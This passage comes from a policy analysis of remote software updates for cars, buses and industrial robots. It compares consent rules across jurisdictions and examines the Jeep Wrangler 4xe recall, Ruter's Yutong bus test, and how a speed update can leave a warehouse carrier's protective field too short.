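In China, the technical guideline attached to the 2025 notice requires carmakers to obtain the user's confirmation before an update. They must first state the update's purpose, the changes, the expected duration and the functions that will be unavailable, and they must report the result afterwards. CMS reads this as covering any remote update. The guideline makes no exception for security patches or recall repairs, and it does not specify how long an owner may withhold confirmation or whether the carmaker may switch off features in the meantime.

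That omission matters because carmakers in China rely heavily on remote repairs. In 2024, they carried out 19 recalls by remote update, covering 4.068 million cars, according to Huanqiu. That was 36% of all the cars recalled there that year. If one owner in twenty had refused, about 200,000 cars would have kept a known defect.

Chinese owners have complained most loudly about "battery locking", in which an update limits how much of a battery the car can use. The limit can reduce the risk of fire but shortens the car's range. In May 2026, the state broadcaster CCTV reported that there had been more than 12,000 complaints about it in March alone and that regulators had summoned eight carmakers. All eight denied being summoned (Zhang and Xiao, 2026, *BYD, Tesla, and Six Other Carmakers Deny Report Chinese Authorities Called Them*). CCTV then corrected its report to say that the summonses dated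 back to 2020 and concerned several problems, including battery fires and sudden acceleration. The carmakers' association called the circulating reports seriously inconsistent with the facts, so the 12,000 figure is doubtful.

An older, better-established case dates from 2021, when the China Consumers Association criticized the carmaker WM Motor for limiting the batteries of its EX5 by remote update after several cars caught fire, according to ifeng. The same article describes a March 2026 government notice that banned silent forced updates, but Zhang and Xiao's account of the rules does not mention this ban.

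Battery locking is a hard case for a rule based on consent. Owners have a strong complaint when a carmaker secretly takes away range that they paid for. Sun Yuhao, a lawyer cited by Zhang and Xiao, argues that a dangerous battery calls for a recall, not a hidden restriction. A recall would end the secrecy, but an owner who knows about the danger may still prefer to keep the full range and park the car under an apartment building, putting the residents at risk.

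In the United States, no federal rule requires a carmaker to tell owners about an ordinary update or ask their permission. A private owner may ignore a recall letter, but federal law bars rental companies with 35 or more cars from renting out a recalled car before it is repaired.

After the Volkswagen diesel scandal, German authorities required new engine software, which workshops installed. When private owners refused it, local registration offices banned some of their cars from the road, and in 2018 the higher administrative court in Münster upheld such bans.

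### European consumer law

Two EU directives from 2019 add rights for consumers, though neither was written mainly for driving software. The Sale of Goods Directive covers products with built-in software, including cars. The seller must make sure the buyer receives the updates needed to keep the product as the contract promised. Under the directive's preamble, the buyer may choose not to install them. If she does not install an update within a reasonable time, the seller is not liable for a fault caused solely by its absence, provided that she was told about the update and the consequences of skipping it.

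The Digital Content Directive covers software and online services that consumers buy separately, which could include a driving feature rented by the month. A company may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service working as promised only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason. It must tell the customer clearly about the change and charge nothing extra for it. If the change harms the customer's use of the service in more than a minor way, she may cancel free of charge within 30 days, unless the company lets her keep the unchanged version at no extra cost.

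The directive comes closer than R156 to giving customers a right to keep the old software, but the company can let the customer end the contract instead. It would not help much with the lane-change model, because the driver behind has to brake harder, while the customer gets through traffic slightly faster and suffers no harm that the directive recognizes.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's most detailed rules on accepting updates are in the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for products that contain software and can connect to other devices or networks. The act covers warehouse robots and robot vacuum cleaners but excludes cars, vans, trucks and buses, which fall under the EU's vehicle safety regulation.

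Automatic security updates are the default for these products where suitable. The text that Danish Standards reproduces requires manufacturers to offer "a clear and easy-to-use opt-out mechanism", notify users of available updates and let them postpone installation temporarily. The preamble adds that users should be able to approve the download and installation as a final step (European Union's *Recital 56 Automatic security updates* (2024)). It also exempts products whose users would not expect automatic updates, particularly in industrial settings where an update could interrupt operations. A factory robot may therefore not update automatically, but its manufacturer still has to offer the patches.

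The Act does not give users a way to return to the previous version. It requires a way to reset a product to its original state, but a reset that also restored the original software would bring back every security hole fixed since the sale.

The Act's annex of essential requirements also obliges manufacturers to provide security updates separately from updates that change functions, "where technically feasible". Parliament had asked for this separation during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *Horizontal cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*. Separate updates let a warehouse refuse a new route planner and still fix a vulnerability in its robots' radio software. However, a manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version of its software may patch only the newest version, as long as users can move to it for free and without extra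 costs for their equipment. A warehouse that keeps refusing new functions could eventually stop receiving security patches for the version it runs.

Most of this is not yet in force. According to a European Commission document, the duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents began on September 11, 2026, but the rules on updates apply from December 11, 2027. They will cover products already on the market by then only if someone substantially modifies them afterward. A robot sold in 2026 may therefore work for years without these protections.

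The exclusion of vehicles is understandable, since UN regulations already cover their cybersecurity and updates. But R156 is meant to keep approved vehicles compliant and does not address whether owners can refuse or postpone an update. By 2028, owners of new robot vacuum cleaners in Germany will have a clearer right to postpone a patch than car owners will.

### The price of declining

Carmakers often let owners decide whether to install an update but attach consequences to refusing. In its owner's manuals, Tesla has for several years told drivers to install updates as soon as they are available. According to the manuals, the warranty does not cover harm that results from failing to install an update, and refusing one can make some features inaccessible and limit Tesla's ability to diagnose and service the car. Tesla also states there that owners cannot return to an earlier version.

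In terms of the five powers, a Tesla owner can postpone an update but cannot reverse it, and declining it has consequences that grow over time. The warranty term applies only to harm caused by the missing update and does not cancel the rest of the warranty. Most owners probably care more about losing features and service. Some of that loss is unavoidable, such as when the map format changes. But the manuals do not distinguish features that stop working for technical reasons from those the company could have kept running, so an owner who declines the lane-change model cannot tell in advance what she will lose. She may also bear more of the blame after a crash.

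### The Jeep update of October 2025

On October 10, 2025, Jeep's parent company Stellantis released a remote update for the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid off-road car. The update was meant to improve the connectivity features of the car's screen system, according to Mopar Insiders' *Jeep® Wrangler 4xe Over-The-Air (OTA) Update Leaves Owners Stranded*. After the update, some cars lost drive power, in some cases at highway speed.

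The company traced the loss of power to the wheels to an update of the telematics module, which connects the car to the mobile network. After the update, the module communicated incompletely with the processor that controls the hybrid drive. That processor could reset while the car was moving, without any warning to the driver, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025).

*Jeep Software Update Causes Major Powertrain Glitches in Wrangler 4xe SUVs* reported that owners had to tap a pop-up message to install the update. On Saturday evening the company sent a fix that restored the previous version and installed without the owner's approval. The owner still had to leave the car switched on for at least ten minutes with good reception. A Jeep in an underground garage would have missed the fix and could still have had the fault when its owner drove it on Monday.

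By October 14, NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints and Canada's transport department had received seven. The manufacturer decided on October 16 that the cars had a safety defect. The next day it filed a recall for 24,238 of them, from model years 2023 to 2025. It knew of no accidents or injuries. The recall report describes Saturday's fix as a change to "backend policy", probably meaning rules on the company's servers, and lists the final remedy as still in development. The company wrote to owners asking them to wait for a second notice.

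The recall left out Wranglers without the hybrid drive and hybrids not included in the release. The company drew up its list from its own update records, so it presumably also left out owners who had ignored the pop-up, who were safer without the update.

The Jeep owners could refuse the update that caused a loss of drive power, but not the one that repaired it. Few would have refused the repair, and delivering it quickly mattered more than offering a choice. Agreeing to Friday's update gave them very little protection, because nobody reading a message about connectivity could have foreseen a loss of drive power. Only testing or a slower release could have protected them. Complaints within four days amounted to about 0.8% of the recalled cars. At that rate, a canary group of about 360 cars, updated before the rest, would have had a 95% chance of producing at least one complaint. The recall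 report does not mention a staged rollout.

### Ruter and the Yutong buses

Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding county, tested whether a foreign supplier could access its buses remotely. It drove a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL into an isolated mountain site, and published its findings in late October 2025. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong had digital access to its bus's control systems for updates and diagnostics, and could in theory use it to affect the bus. According to ScandAsia, the access extended to battery and power management, so Yutong could theoretically stop the bus, though Ruter found no evidence that it had. The bus's cameras had no internet connection.

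According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong replied that it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that its updates affect comfort, interface and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. Both accounts may be accurate, since Yutong described what it does with the connection and Ruter had examined what the connection makes possible. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, says Ruter found the buses to be a national security risk. Ruter's own statement was more cautious, describing a theoretical possibility and calling for help from the national authorities.

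If an operator's right to approve updates is only a promise, the vendor can break it, and a thief who steals the vendor's keys can ignore it. An operator that controls the connection doesn't need the promise. The VDL bus accepts changes only through a cable, so VDL cannot alter it without someone at the depot. The operator can easily refuse an update, but every software fix requires a visit to every bus. Ruter found a middle way for the Yutong buses, whose systems are still simple enough for it to isolate a bus quickly and delay update signals, according to Bus-News. Bus-News also reported that flaws in the update platform had already been corrected.

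Ruter then announced stricter security requirements and more protection against hacking, according to Fortune (2025). It did not withdraw the buses. In Denmark, the public transport company Movia, which also runs Yutong buses, began its own review that November. A buyer has the most influence before signing the contract. A public authority ordering hundreds of buses can demand a local switch for updates, but a person buying one Jeep cannot.

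The table sets out the five powers under the rules and in the two cases. "No rule" means the law neither grants nor forbids the power.

| | Told | Asked | Postpone | Decline for good | Go back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R156 | Yes | No rule | No rule | No rule | Only after a failed installation, and a safe state is enough |
| China's 2025 notice | Yes, before and after | Yes | By withholding confirmation | Unclear | No rule |
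| EU Sale of Goods Directive | Yes, for updates the contract requires | Free not to install | Yes | Yes, but the buyer loses some claims | No rule |
| Cyber Resilience Act (from December 2027, not vehicles) | Yes | Optional final approval | Yes, temporarily | Yes, by opting out of automatic updates | Factory reset only |
| US federal law | Only for recalls | No rule | No rule | Private owners may ignore a recall | No rule |
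| Jeep, October 2025 | By a pop-up | Yes for the update, no for the fix | By ignoring the pop-up | Unclear | The company did it for everyone |
| Ruter's Yutong buses | Yes, according to Yutong | Yes, according to Yutong | Ruter can delay the signal | By isolating the bus | Unclear |

### The case for compulsory updates

An owner who refuses a repair exposes other people to the fault. If she declines a fix for a car that fails to detect cyclists in low sun, the cyclists bear most of the risk without having been asked. Requiring the owner's consent protects her, but bystanders have none of the five powers. The Austin school district, for example, could only ask Waymo for a pause.

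Refusals also multiply the versions that a vendor has to support. Suppose a carmaker releases ten updates. If each one contains all the earlier ones and owners may stop at any point, 11 versions can be on the road. If owners may accept or refuse each update separately, there can be 2¹⁰, or 1,024. By Bombarda and colleagues' figures, the tests for two simple driving functions took about 25 hours of simulation. Repeating them for a security patch would take about 275 hours for the 11 versions and almost three years for the 1,024. A vendor can run simulations in parallel, but its engineers can't examine 1,024 versions as closely as 11. Some would run on only a few cars, so the vendor would learn little about their safety from road data.

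Mixed versions could also confuse the people around the machines. Warehouse workers learn how much room a robot leaves them. If half the robots stop a meter away and the other half stop at 40 centimeters, a worker used to one group may misjudge the other.

### The case for refusal

An operator has the strongest case for refusing an update when it knows something the vendor does not. Suppose a bus maker limits battery power in the cold to make the cells last longer, and tests the change on flat roads. An operator in a hilly city would know which route has a steep climb right after a stop, where a full bus could get stuck in January. The vendor could ask about this, but it has less reason to if it can install the update anyway.

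Updates can also introduce faults, as Jeep's did. How long an owner should wait depends on what the update repairs. Let r be the harm per day that the update would prevent, and s the extra harm per day from a bad release. If a fraction p of releases are bad and the vendor withdraws them after T days, an owner who waits D days (longer than T) adds r × D of expected harm and avoids p × s × T. Suppose one release in 50 is bad and the vendor withdraws it after two days. Waiting a week then adds 7r of expected harm and avoids 0.04s. Waiting is safer only if a bad release would do more than 175 times as much extra harm per day as the update would prevent.

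That is a very high bar for a recall repair, so the owner should normally install it at once. The Jeep update repaired no known danger, so r was close to zero and waiting did not make the owner less safe. The same is true of the 40-meter lane-change model. The calculation assumes that the vendor finds the fault within days, so waiting a week would not protect an owner from a fault as rare as Waymo's school bus problem. It also assumes that somebody else installs the update first. If every owner waited a week, the bad release would reach them all on the eighth day.

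Refusal also gives owners some influence over the vendor. A carmaker that needs their agreement has to describe the change well enough to get it, and if 30% of them decline a new driving style, the carmaker learns something that its crash statistics might not show.

### Deferral, security channels and rollback

A deferral window lets the owner or operator postpone an update for a limited time, after which it installs itself. It suits business operators best. Ruter could update five buses and run them on its hardest routes for two weeks before updating the rest, using the five as a canary group under its own operating conditions. Private owners would mostly use the window to let others test the update first, but a careful vendor already provides for this by releasing in stages. The length of the window should depend on the purpose of the update, with perhaps three months for new features and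 a few days for the repair of a known danger, which is long enough to choose a convenient night. A vendor could shorten every window by labeling all its updates as safety repairs, but in the United States it would then have to file a recall for each one, which should discourage this.

A security-only channel lets owners refuse new features without leaving their machines unpatched, which is the worst consequence of refusing. Patching each old version costs the vendor money, so it would reasonably limit how many it supports. If it supported only the newest version and one stable older version, the simulation time in the earlier example would fall from 275 hours to 50. The owner of the lane-change car could then stay on the 60-meter model for a year or two, though not forever. Security patches can still cause regressions. Jeep's update changed the telematics module, the kind of component that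 security patches often touch, and a patch there could have broken the same link.

A guaranteed rollback would let owners try an update without being stuck with it. Vehicles with A/B partitions already keep the old version, so the technical obstacle is smaller than Tesla's refusal might suggest. Security is a better reason to refuse, because an attacker could also reinstall old software to exploit its vulnerabilities. A vendor can avoid this by offering the old driving model with the new patches, but only if it already has a separate channel for security updates. Storage also limits rollback, because the next release overwrites the old version. A right to go back for 30 days, with no other release in between, would have been enough for the Jeep's owners if the company had not acted first.

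For some behavior, a setting would be simpler than any of these. The carmaker could install the new network in every car and let the owner choose a minimum gap of 40 or 60 meters. It would have to test both settings, but all its cars would run the same software and receive the same patches. Ten such settings would again produce 1,024 combinations, so this works only for the few choices that matter most to drivers.

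None of these compromises justifies keeping a dangerous fault indefinitely. If an owner misses the deadline for a safety repair or blocks the connection, the vendor or regulator has to decide how strictly to enforce it. Banning the car from the road, as Germany did with the diesels, makes sense for faulty brakes. For a fault in driver assistance, it would be enough to switch off the assistance until she installs the repair, because she can still drive the car herself. A robotaxi or an unstaffed warehouse carrier has no driver to take over, so one with a known dangerous fault must be repaired, work within tighter limits or stop.

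## Updating robots that work in factories and warehouses

An industrial robot's safety depends on its installation as much as on the machine itself, so nobody can test it for factories in general. A carmaker, by contrast, can test a car for roads in general and get an approval that holds in both Hamburg and Naples. A vendor that sends an update to a robot may know the machine but not how it is installed.

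### What the integrator assumed

Before a robot starts work, the integrator writes a risk assessment that lists the robot's tasks, the ways it could hurt someone and the measures that prevent this. Many of those measures depend on numbers such as the robot's top speed, stopping distance and heaviest load, and the size of the zone its sensors monitor. If an update changes one of these numbers, a measure can stop working even though nobody has changed the measure itself.

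Some robot arms work behind a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when a person breaks one. The integrator has to place the curtain far enough away for the arm to stop before the person reaches it. The usual calculation, from the standard ISO 13855, assumes that people walk at 1.6 m/s. If the arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop, the curtain has to stand at least 0.8 meters away, plus an allowance for reaching through the beams. If an update makes the arm move more smoothly but lengthens the stop to 0.7 seconds, the required distance grows to 1.12 meters plus the allowance, and a curtain installed at the old minimum is too close.

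The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part, covers the robot itself and treats it as an incomplete machine. The second part, according to ISO, covers the integration of robot applications and cells, from design and commissioning to disposal. An application is the robot with its gripper, workpieces and task, and a cell adds the fences and other safeguards around it.

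The 2025 edition made the integrator's assumptions more explicit. The 2011 version of the first part required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. A safety function is one whose failure would increase a risk, such as a monitored speed limit. An annex to the second part gives each function a default performance level, a grade for how rarely it may fail dangerously. According to IBF Solutions, an Austrian machine-safety firm, an integrator can adopt the default or justify another level through a detailed risk assessment. A speed monitor with a high performance level can still be set to the wrong limit.

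In ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, ISO (2023) warns that the condition of the operating zone strongly affects safety, and explains in an annex how to prepare the zone. Pilz (2023), a safety equipment maker, says trucks may go faster in "restricted zones" only after a detailed hazard assessment and additional protective measures. A vendor that raises a truck's speed may therefore create work for the people who look after the building.

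### A faster robot in the same aisle

Suppose a warehouse uses 40 driverless carriers in aisles where people also pick orders. A laser scanner on the front of each carrier monitors a protective field 1.5 meters long, and the carrier brakes if anyone enters it. The carriers' top speed is 1.2 m/s, about walking pace. The vendor then sends an update that raises the top speed to 1.8 m/s so that the carriers can make more deliveries.

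A carrier with speed v, reaction time t and braking deceleration a needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop. With t = 0.5 seconds and a = 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance increases from 0.60 + 0.48 = 1.08 meters to 0.90 + 1.08 = 1.98 meters. The braking distance more than doubles when speed rises by half because it depends on the square of the speed.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
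| Top speed | 1.2 m/s | 1.8 m/s |
| Distance covered before the brakes act | 0.60 m | 0.90 m |
| Braking distance | 0.48 m | 1.08 m |
| Stopping distance | 1.08 m | 1.98 m |
| Room to spare in the 1.5 m field | 0.42 m | None (0.48 m short) |
| Speed on reaching a person 1.5 m ahead | Stops first | 1.2 m/s |
| Weakest braking that stops within the field | 0.8 m/s² | 2.7 m/s² |

If a picker steps out 1.5 meters ahead of an updated carrier, the carrier travels 0.9 meters before its brakes act, leaving 0.6 meters to stop. It hits the picker at 1.2 m/s, which was its full speed the day before. The field is long enough for speeds up to 1.5 m/s, so a smaller increase would have been safe on a good floor.

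The last row of the table shows how much depends on the site. At the old speed, the carrier would still stop in time if a dusty floor or a heavy pallet cut its braking to about half the normal strength. At the new speed, it would need brakes almost twice as strong as it has, and braking that hard might throw the load off.

A longer protective field would solve the problem where there is room for it. In a narrow aisle, a field of more than two meters would overlap the racks at every corner and keep stopping the carrier. Carriers therefore switch fields as their speed changes, and somebody has to verify each field at commissioning, according to Fabrico, a maintenance-software company. Nobody at this warehouse has verified a field for 1.8 m/s.

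It is not obvious who would notice that the carriers' protective fields are too short for their new speed. The vendor's tests may have passed because its test floor had space for a longer field. The integrator finished its work at commissioning and may no longer have a contract. The warehouse manager sees more deliveries. Pickers see faster carriers and may complain, but they can't see where the protective field ends. The protective field is seldom needed, because the carriers' ordinary navigation slows them for people it detects early. The warehouse could run for weeks before someone steps out from between two racks and the shortfall matters.

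Routine checks would not find the fault quickly either. Fabrico recommends checking at every shift that the scanner windows are clean, the warning devices work and people can reach the emergency stops. The carrier would pass all of these checks after the update. It would fail a periodic test of the brakes and the field, done at full speed with a standard test object. If the warehouse runs this test once a year and the update arrives at a random time, the fault will go undetected for six months on average.

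### Safeguards that an update cannot change

The best protection is a limit enforced outside the software that the vendor updates. Many carriers have one computer that plans routes and a separate certified safety controller that reads the scanner and wheel sensors and can cut the drive. If the safety controller enforces a limit of 1.3 m/s and the updated planner commands a speed of 1.8 m/s, the controller stops the carrier. Repeated stops across a fleet of forty carriers would disrupt the morning's work, but they would make it obvious that something had changed.

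This works only if the safety controller monitors speed. TÜV Rheinland (2021), a testing company, lists speed, stability, load and steering among the functions that a driverless truck's control system must control safely. A controller that monitors only the field would stop the carrier when someone entered the field, but too late.

The protection also fails if the vendor's package can rewrite the safety controller's settings, because the site then loses control of the protective fields. Vendors have a good reason to send everything together, since mismatched parts cause faults. A sensible compromise is for the vendor to supply the new field, which the controller applies only when a person at the site unlocks the change after a test in the actual aisles. Until then the carriers stay at 1.2 m/s.

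Locking the settings also makes them quick to check. The safety controller computes a checksum, a short code that changes if any of its settings change. The integrator records the code in the risk assessment, and a technician checks it after every update. A matching code shows that the fields and limits are the same, but not that the carrier still brakes as well. For example, an update meant to protect fragile loads might reduce the braking from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s². At the old speed the stopping distance would then be 1.56 meters, just too long for the field, and only a braking test would reveal the problem because every locked setting would be unchanged.

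The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will soon require manufacturers to set the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators will be allowed to change settings in a way that could cause danger, even while the machine is learning. This ban does not mention changes that the vendor sends. The regulation also requires a machine to identify the software it needs for safe operation and to keep that information easily accessible at all times, so a technician can at least see that a version has changed.

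### The employer's duties

A warehouse operator must provide its workers with a safe workplace, whoever wrote the update. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA, which enforces the act, has no standard specifically for industrial robots, so its inspectors rely on this general duty and on broader rules such as those on machine guarding. They can use industry standards, including the American version of ISO 10218, as evidence that the industry recognizes a hazard.

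OSHA would also have to show that the warehouse knew about the hazard or could have found it with reasonable diligence. If the vendor raised the speed overnight without notice, the warehouse has a plausible defense on the first day, but a much weaker one after supervisors have watched carriers move 50% faster for a month. A warehouse that ignored a clear notice has almost no defense. The rule could tempt a site to leave release notes unread, but an inspector would probably treat that as a lack of diligence.

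In Europe, employers have duties even before anyone has recognized a danger. The EU's Framework Directive of 1989 requires them to assess risks, consult workers about new technology and train them when equipment changes. The Work Equipment Directive of 2009 adds special inspections by competent people after events that could make equipment unsafe, and it lists modification work as an example. A 50% increase in a robot's speed is a modification in any ordinary sense, although the drafters were probably thinking of physical work by mechanics. German law more explicitly requires employers to judge, for each change to work equipment, whether it requires an inspection and whether they have taken on a manufacturer's duties.

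Neither system helps if the employer never learns of the update. The Machinery Regulation leaves the protection of workers during use to the member states, so the vendor's duties and the employer's come from different laws. The regulation does not require the vendor to ask the employer before changing a robot.

### Substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and replaces a directive from 2006, according to EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* (2025), a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency. It covers factory robots and driverless trucks but not road vehicles. It defines a substantial modification, which the 2006 directive did not. A change is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

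- Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- It is "not foreseen or planned by the manufacturer".
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The danger requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

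The speed update is a digital change and increases an existing risk. Whether it meets the last condition depends on the building. In a warehouse with wide aisles, someone can lengthen the existing scanner's field, and that is hard to call a new protective device. A warehouse is much closer to the definition if it needs a second scanner connected to the safety controller, or if its tall loads might tip when a carrier brakes from 1.8 m/s.

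Anyone who carries out a substantial modification legally becomes the manufacturer of the affected machine. Suppose the warehouse's own technician sets the speed to 1.8 m/s in a menu, beyond the range in the manual, and adds the second scanner. The warehouse then has to assess the risks, write the technical documentation, carry out a conformity assessment and declare on its sole responsibility that the carriers comply. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt.

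Companies can assess most machines themselves. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), an independent body must assess machines in six high-risk categories. These include safety components whose behavior evolves through machine learning, which could cover a scanner that learns to recognize people. A warehouse that substantially modified such a component would have to hire an independent body to assess it, as the original maker did.

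The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who count as the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the product needs no new guards. A robot dealer that sends customers its own traffic software could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties through a much smaller change than the warehouse could.

### Whether a vendor's planned update escapes the test

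The vendor of a complete carrier is its manufacturer and plans its own updates. So the definition, read literally, never covers those updates, however much they change the machine. The regulation's definition of a machine's lifetime fits this reading, since it includes digital modifications that the manufacturer foresaw.

On a stricter reading, the manufacturer must have foreseen the change when it first assessed the machine, so a speed increase that the vendor thought of three years after the sale does not count. This reading serves the purpose of the rule better, because people in the aisle face the same danger whoever raised the speed. But the text sets no date by which the manufacturer must have made its plan.

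The drafting history also favors the vendor. The proposal in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2021) covered changes "not foreseen by the manufacturer" that affected compliance with the safety requirements. The final text added "or planned" and replaced the broad link to compliance with the narrow condition about guards and stability. Both edits reduced the number of updates covered.

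In this case, the vendor avoids a new conformity assessment before the update goes out, but it remains the manufacturer. If it has reason to believe that its carriers no longer comply, it must correct them immediately and inform the authorities of any risk. This duty is much like that of an American carmaker under recall law.

A bare robot arm that cannot perform a specific task by itself is "partly completed machinery", and the integrator that builds it into a working cell is normally the manufacturer of the finished machine. However, the arm's vendor, not the integrator, planned the update that lengthened the stopping time. If the cell now needs a second light curtain and changes to its safety controller, the vendor may have substantially modified the integrator's machine without ever visiting the factory. The vendor could argue that the integrator foresaw updates when it chose a connected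 arm, but this argument is weak if the integrator's documents give a stopping time of 0.5 seconds.

| Who makes the change | The change | Substantial modification? | Who answers as manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor of a complete carrier | Its own update raises the speed to 1.8 m/s | Probably not, because the manufacturer planned it | Vendor, as before |
| Warehouse | It sets 1.4 m/s, within the range in the manual | No, because the manufacturer foresaw it | Vendor, as before |
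| Warehouse | It sets 1.8 m/s, beyond the manual, and has to add a scanner and modify the safety controller | Yes | Warehouse |
| Vendor of an arm in an integrator's cell | Its update lengthens the stop, and the cell needs another light curtain and a modified safety controller | Arguably yes | Arm vendor, for the affected machine |
| Distributor | It installs its own software, which might affect compliance | It need not be | Distributor |

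Companies have little official guidance on these cases. The European Commission is writing a non-binding guide to the regulation, and its expert group endorsed four chapters on November 5, 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The chapters cover cybersecurity and control systems, seats and restraints, vibration, and overhead power lines. None covers substantial modification, and the text on autonomous mobile machines is unfinished.

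A carrier that goes on the market before January 20, 2027, only has to meet the 2006 directive. Someone who substantially modifies it in 2028 probably becomes a manufacturer under the new rules, because the definition of substantial modification covers machines already in service and has no exception for old ones. A court may have to settle this question, which affects most robots now in use.

### The AI Act's rule on predetermined changes

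The EU's AI Act has a similar test but is clearer about when the provider must have planned a change. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a high-risk AI system that has passed its assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's general definition also excludes only changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may need a new assessment.

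Under this rule, the carrier's vendor could have stated at the outset that its learned traffic planner might raise speeds to 1.5 m/s, and shown that the 1.5-meter field was long enough at that speed. A later increase to 1.4 m/s would then have needed no new assessment, while an increase to 1.8 m/s, which is beyond the plan, might well have needed one. A vendor can still improve its product this way, but it has to commit to a limit before anyone knows which improvements will be profitable.

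Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act no longer applies to AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, and moved machinery to a list of products to which only a few other articles of the Act apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the aim was to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules for one machine, such as a truck with a vision system that detects people. EUROGIP, a French organization that follows occupational risks in Europe, describes the change as reorganizing the duties without removing them.

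The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Article 43 is missing from that list too, so the Commission has no duty to carry over the rule on predetermined changes. Parts of the rule may still be carried over indirectly, because the AI Act's documentation rules require a description of predetermined changes and its quality management article requires procedures for handling modifications. But the description would have little effect if departing from it did not trigger a new assessment.

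Until then, the Machinery Regulation's looser test governs updates to a robot's learned safety functions. The Commission could fix much of this in its guide by treating a change as planned only if the manufacturer's original risk assessment covered it. Vendors could assess ranges of speed, load and braking instead of single values, which would answer most of the objection they would raise, that nobody can foresee five years of software.

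Vendors may also try to avoid the AI requirements by calling a component an efficiency tool. The Omnibus excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of performance or convenience, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A planner that sets a carrier's speed near people therefore counts as a safety component, even if the vendor sells it as a way to move more pallets.

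### Accepting an update at the site

Since no regulator checks most robot updates in advance, the site is the last place where anyone can check an update against the building. A workable procedure has five steps: notice, impact assessment, a trial on one robot, sign-off and a briefing for workers. Whether the site can insist on these steps depends on its contract with the vendor.

The notice should arrive perhaps two weeks before the update. It should give the version number, describe any change in speed, acceleration, braking, load, protective fields, routes or tasks, and list which of these have not changed. Describing the speed update as "improved traffic flow" would be accurate but would not give the warehouse the information it needs.

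To assess an update's impact, a safety engineer or the integrator compares the notice with the numbers in the risk assessment. In the example, this takes a few minutes and shows that the carriers must either stay at or below 1.5 m/s or have a longer field. Most updates will change none of the listed numbers. Updates to learned models are harder to assess, because the vendor may not know how closely a retrained carrier will pass a person. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that changes in tools, calibration and human behavior, as well as software, can alter a robot's risk. If the warehouse has moved its racks since commissioning, the old numbers may be wrong before any update arrives.

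The trial starts in a closed aisle, where one carrier runs at full speed with the heaviest load on the slipperiest stretch of floor. A technician places a test object in its path and measures how far short of it the carrier stops, perhaps ten times. Recording the distance as well as the pass is useful because a carrier that stops five centimeters short has almost no margin. The carrier then works a few ordinary shifts while someone watches how it behaves near people.

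Testing an update on one carrier does not show how forty will behave together, for instance when two fast ones meet at a junction, so a group of five is a sensible next stage. Some fleets also have a central server that directs every carrier. A change to that server affects all of them at once, so it cannot be tried on one robot first. The warehouse would have to test it outside working hours or ask the vendor for a separate test server.

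At sign-off, a named person with the authority to refuse the update records the version, the checksum, the measured distances and the date, and amends the risk assessment. This person should not be the manager whose delivery figures improve when the carriers move faster. If the safety settings have changed, the integrator should also sign.

The briefing has to reach the night shift, temporary workers, cleaners and truck drivers who cross the loading dock. It should cover what the robots now do differently and how to report a close call. A briefing cannot make up for a failed test. If a robot carrier needs two meters to stop but can detect people only one and a half meters away, telling workers to keep their distance does not remove the danger.

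If the vendor updates every two weeks and each update takes half a day, the site spends 13 working days a year on updates, compared with two for quarterly releases. Security patches need a shorter process, such as a checksum comparison and one braking test on the day they arrive. A workshop with six robots and no safety engineer will probably ask the vendor or the integrator to do the checks. If the vendor does them, it judges whether its own change suits the building.

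No published survey seems to have measured how often sites follow such a procedure. Fabrico advises customers to re-verify after every software update, new route or new load, but this advice is not evidence that they do so. Injury records do not help either, because the form American employers use to describe an injury has no field for a machine's software version.

New machines in Europe will soon have to show which safety-relevant software they run, so an inspector could easily compare the version on a robot with the version in the site's risk assessment. If the two differ, the site has not accounted for at least one update in its assessment.

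## What robot subscription contracts say about updates

A warehouse can insist on notice, a trial and a sign-off before an update only if its contract with the vendor gives it those rights. The law lets some owners refuse or postpone updates, but a business that rents robots depends mostly on the terms it signed. Standard terms from five robot companies are public, and none of them requires the company to warn customers before an update changes how a robot behaves.

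### The documents

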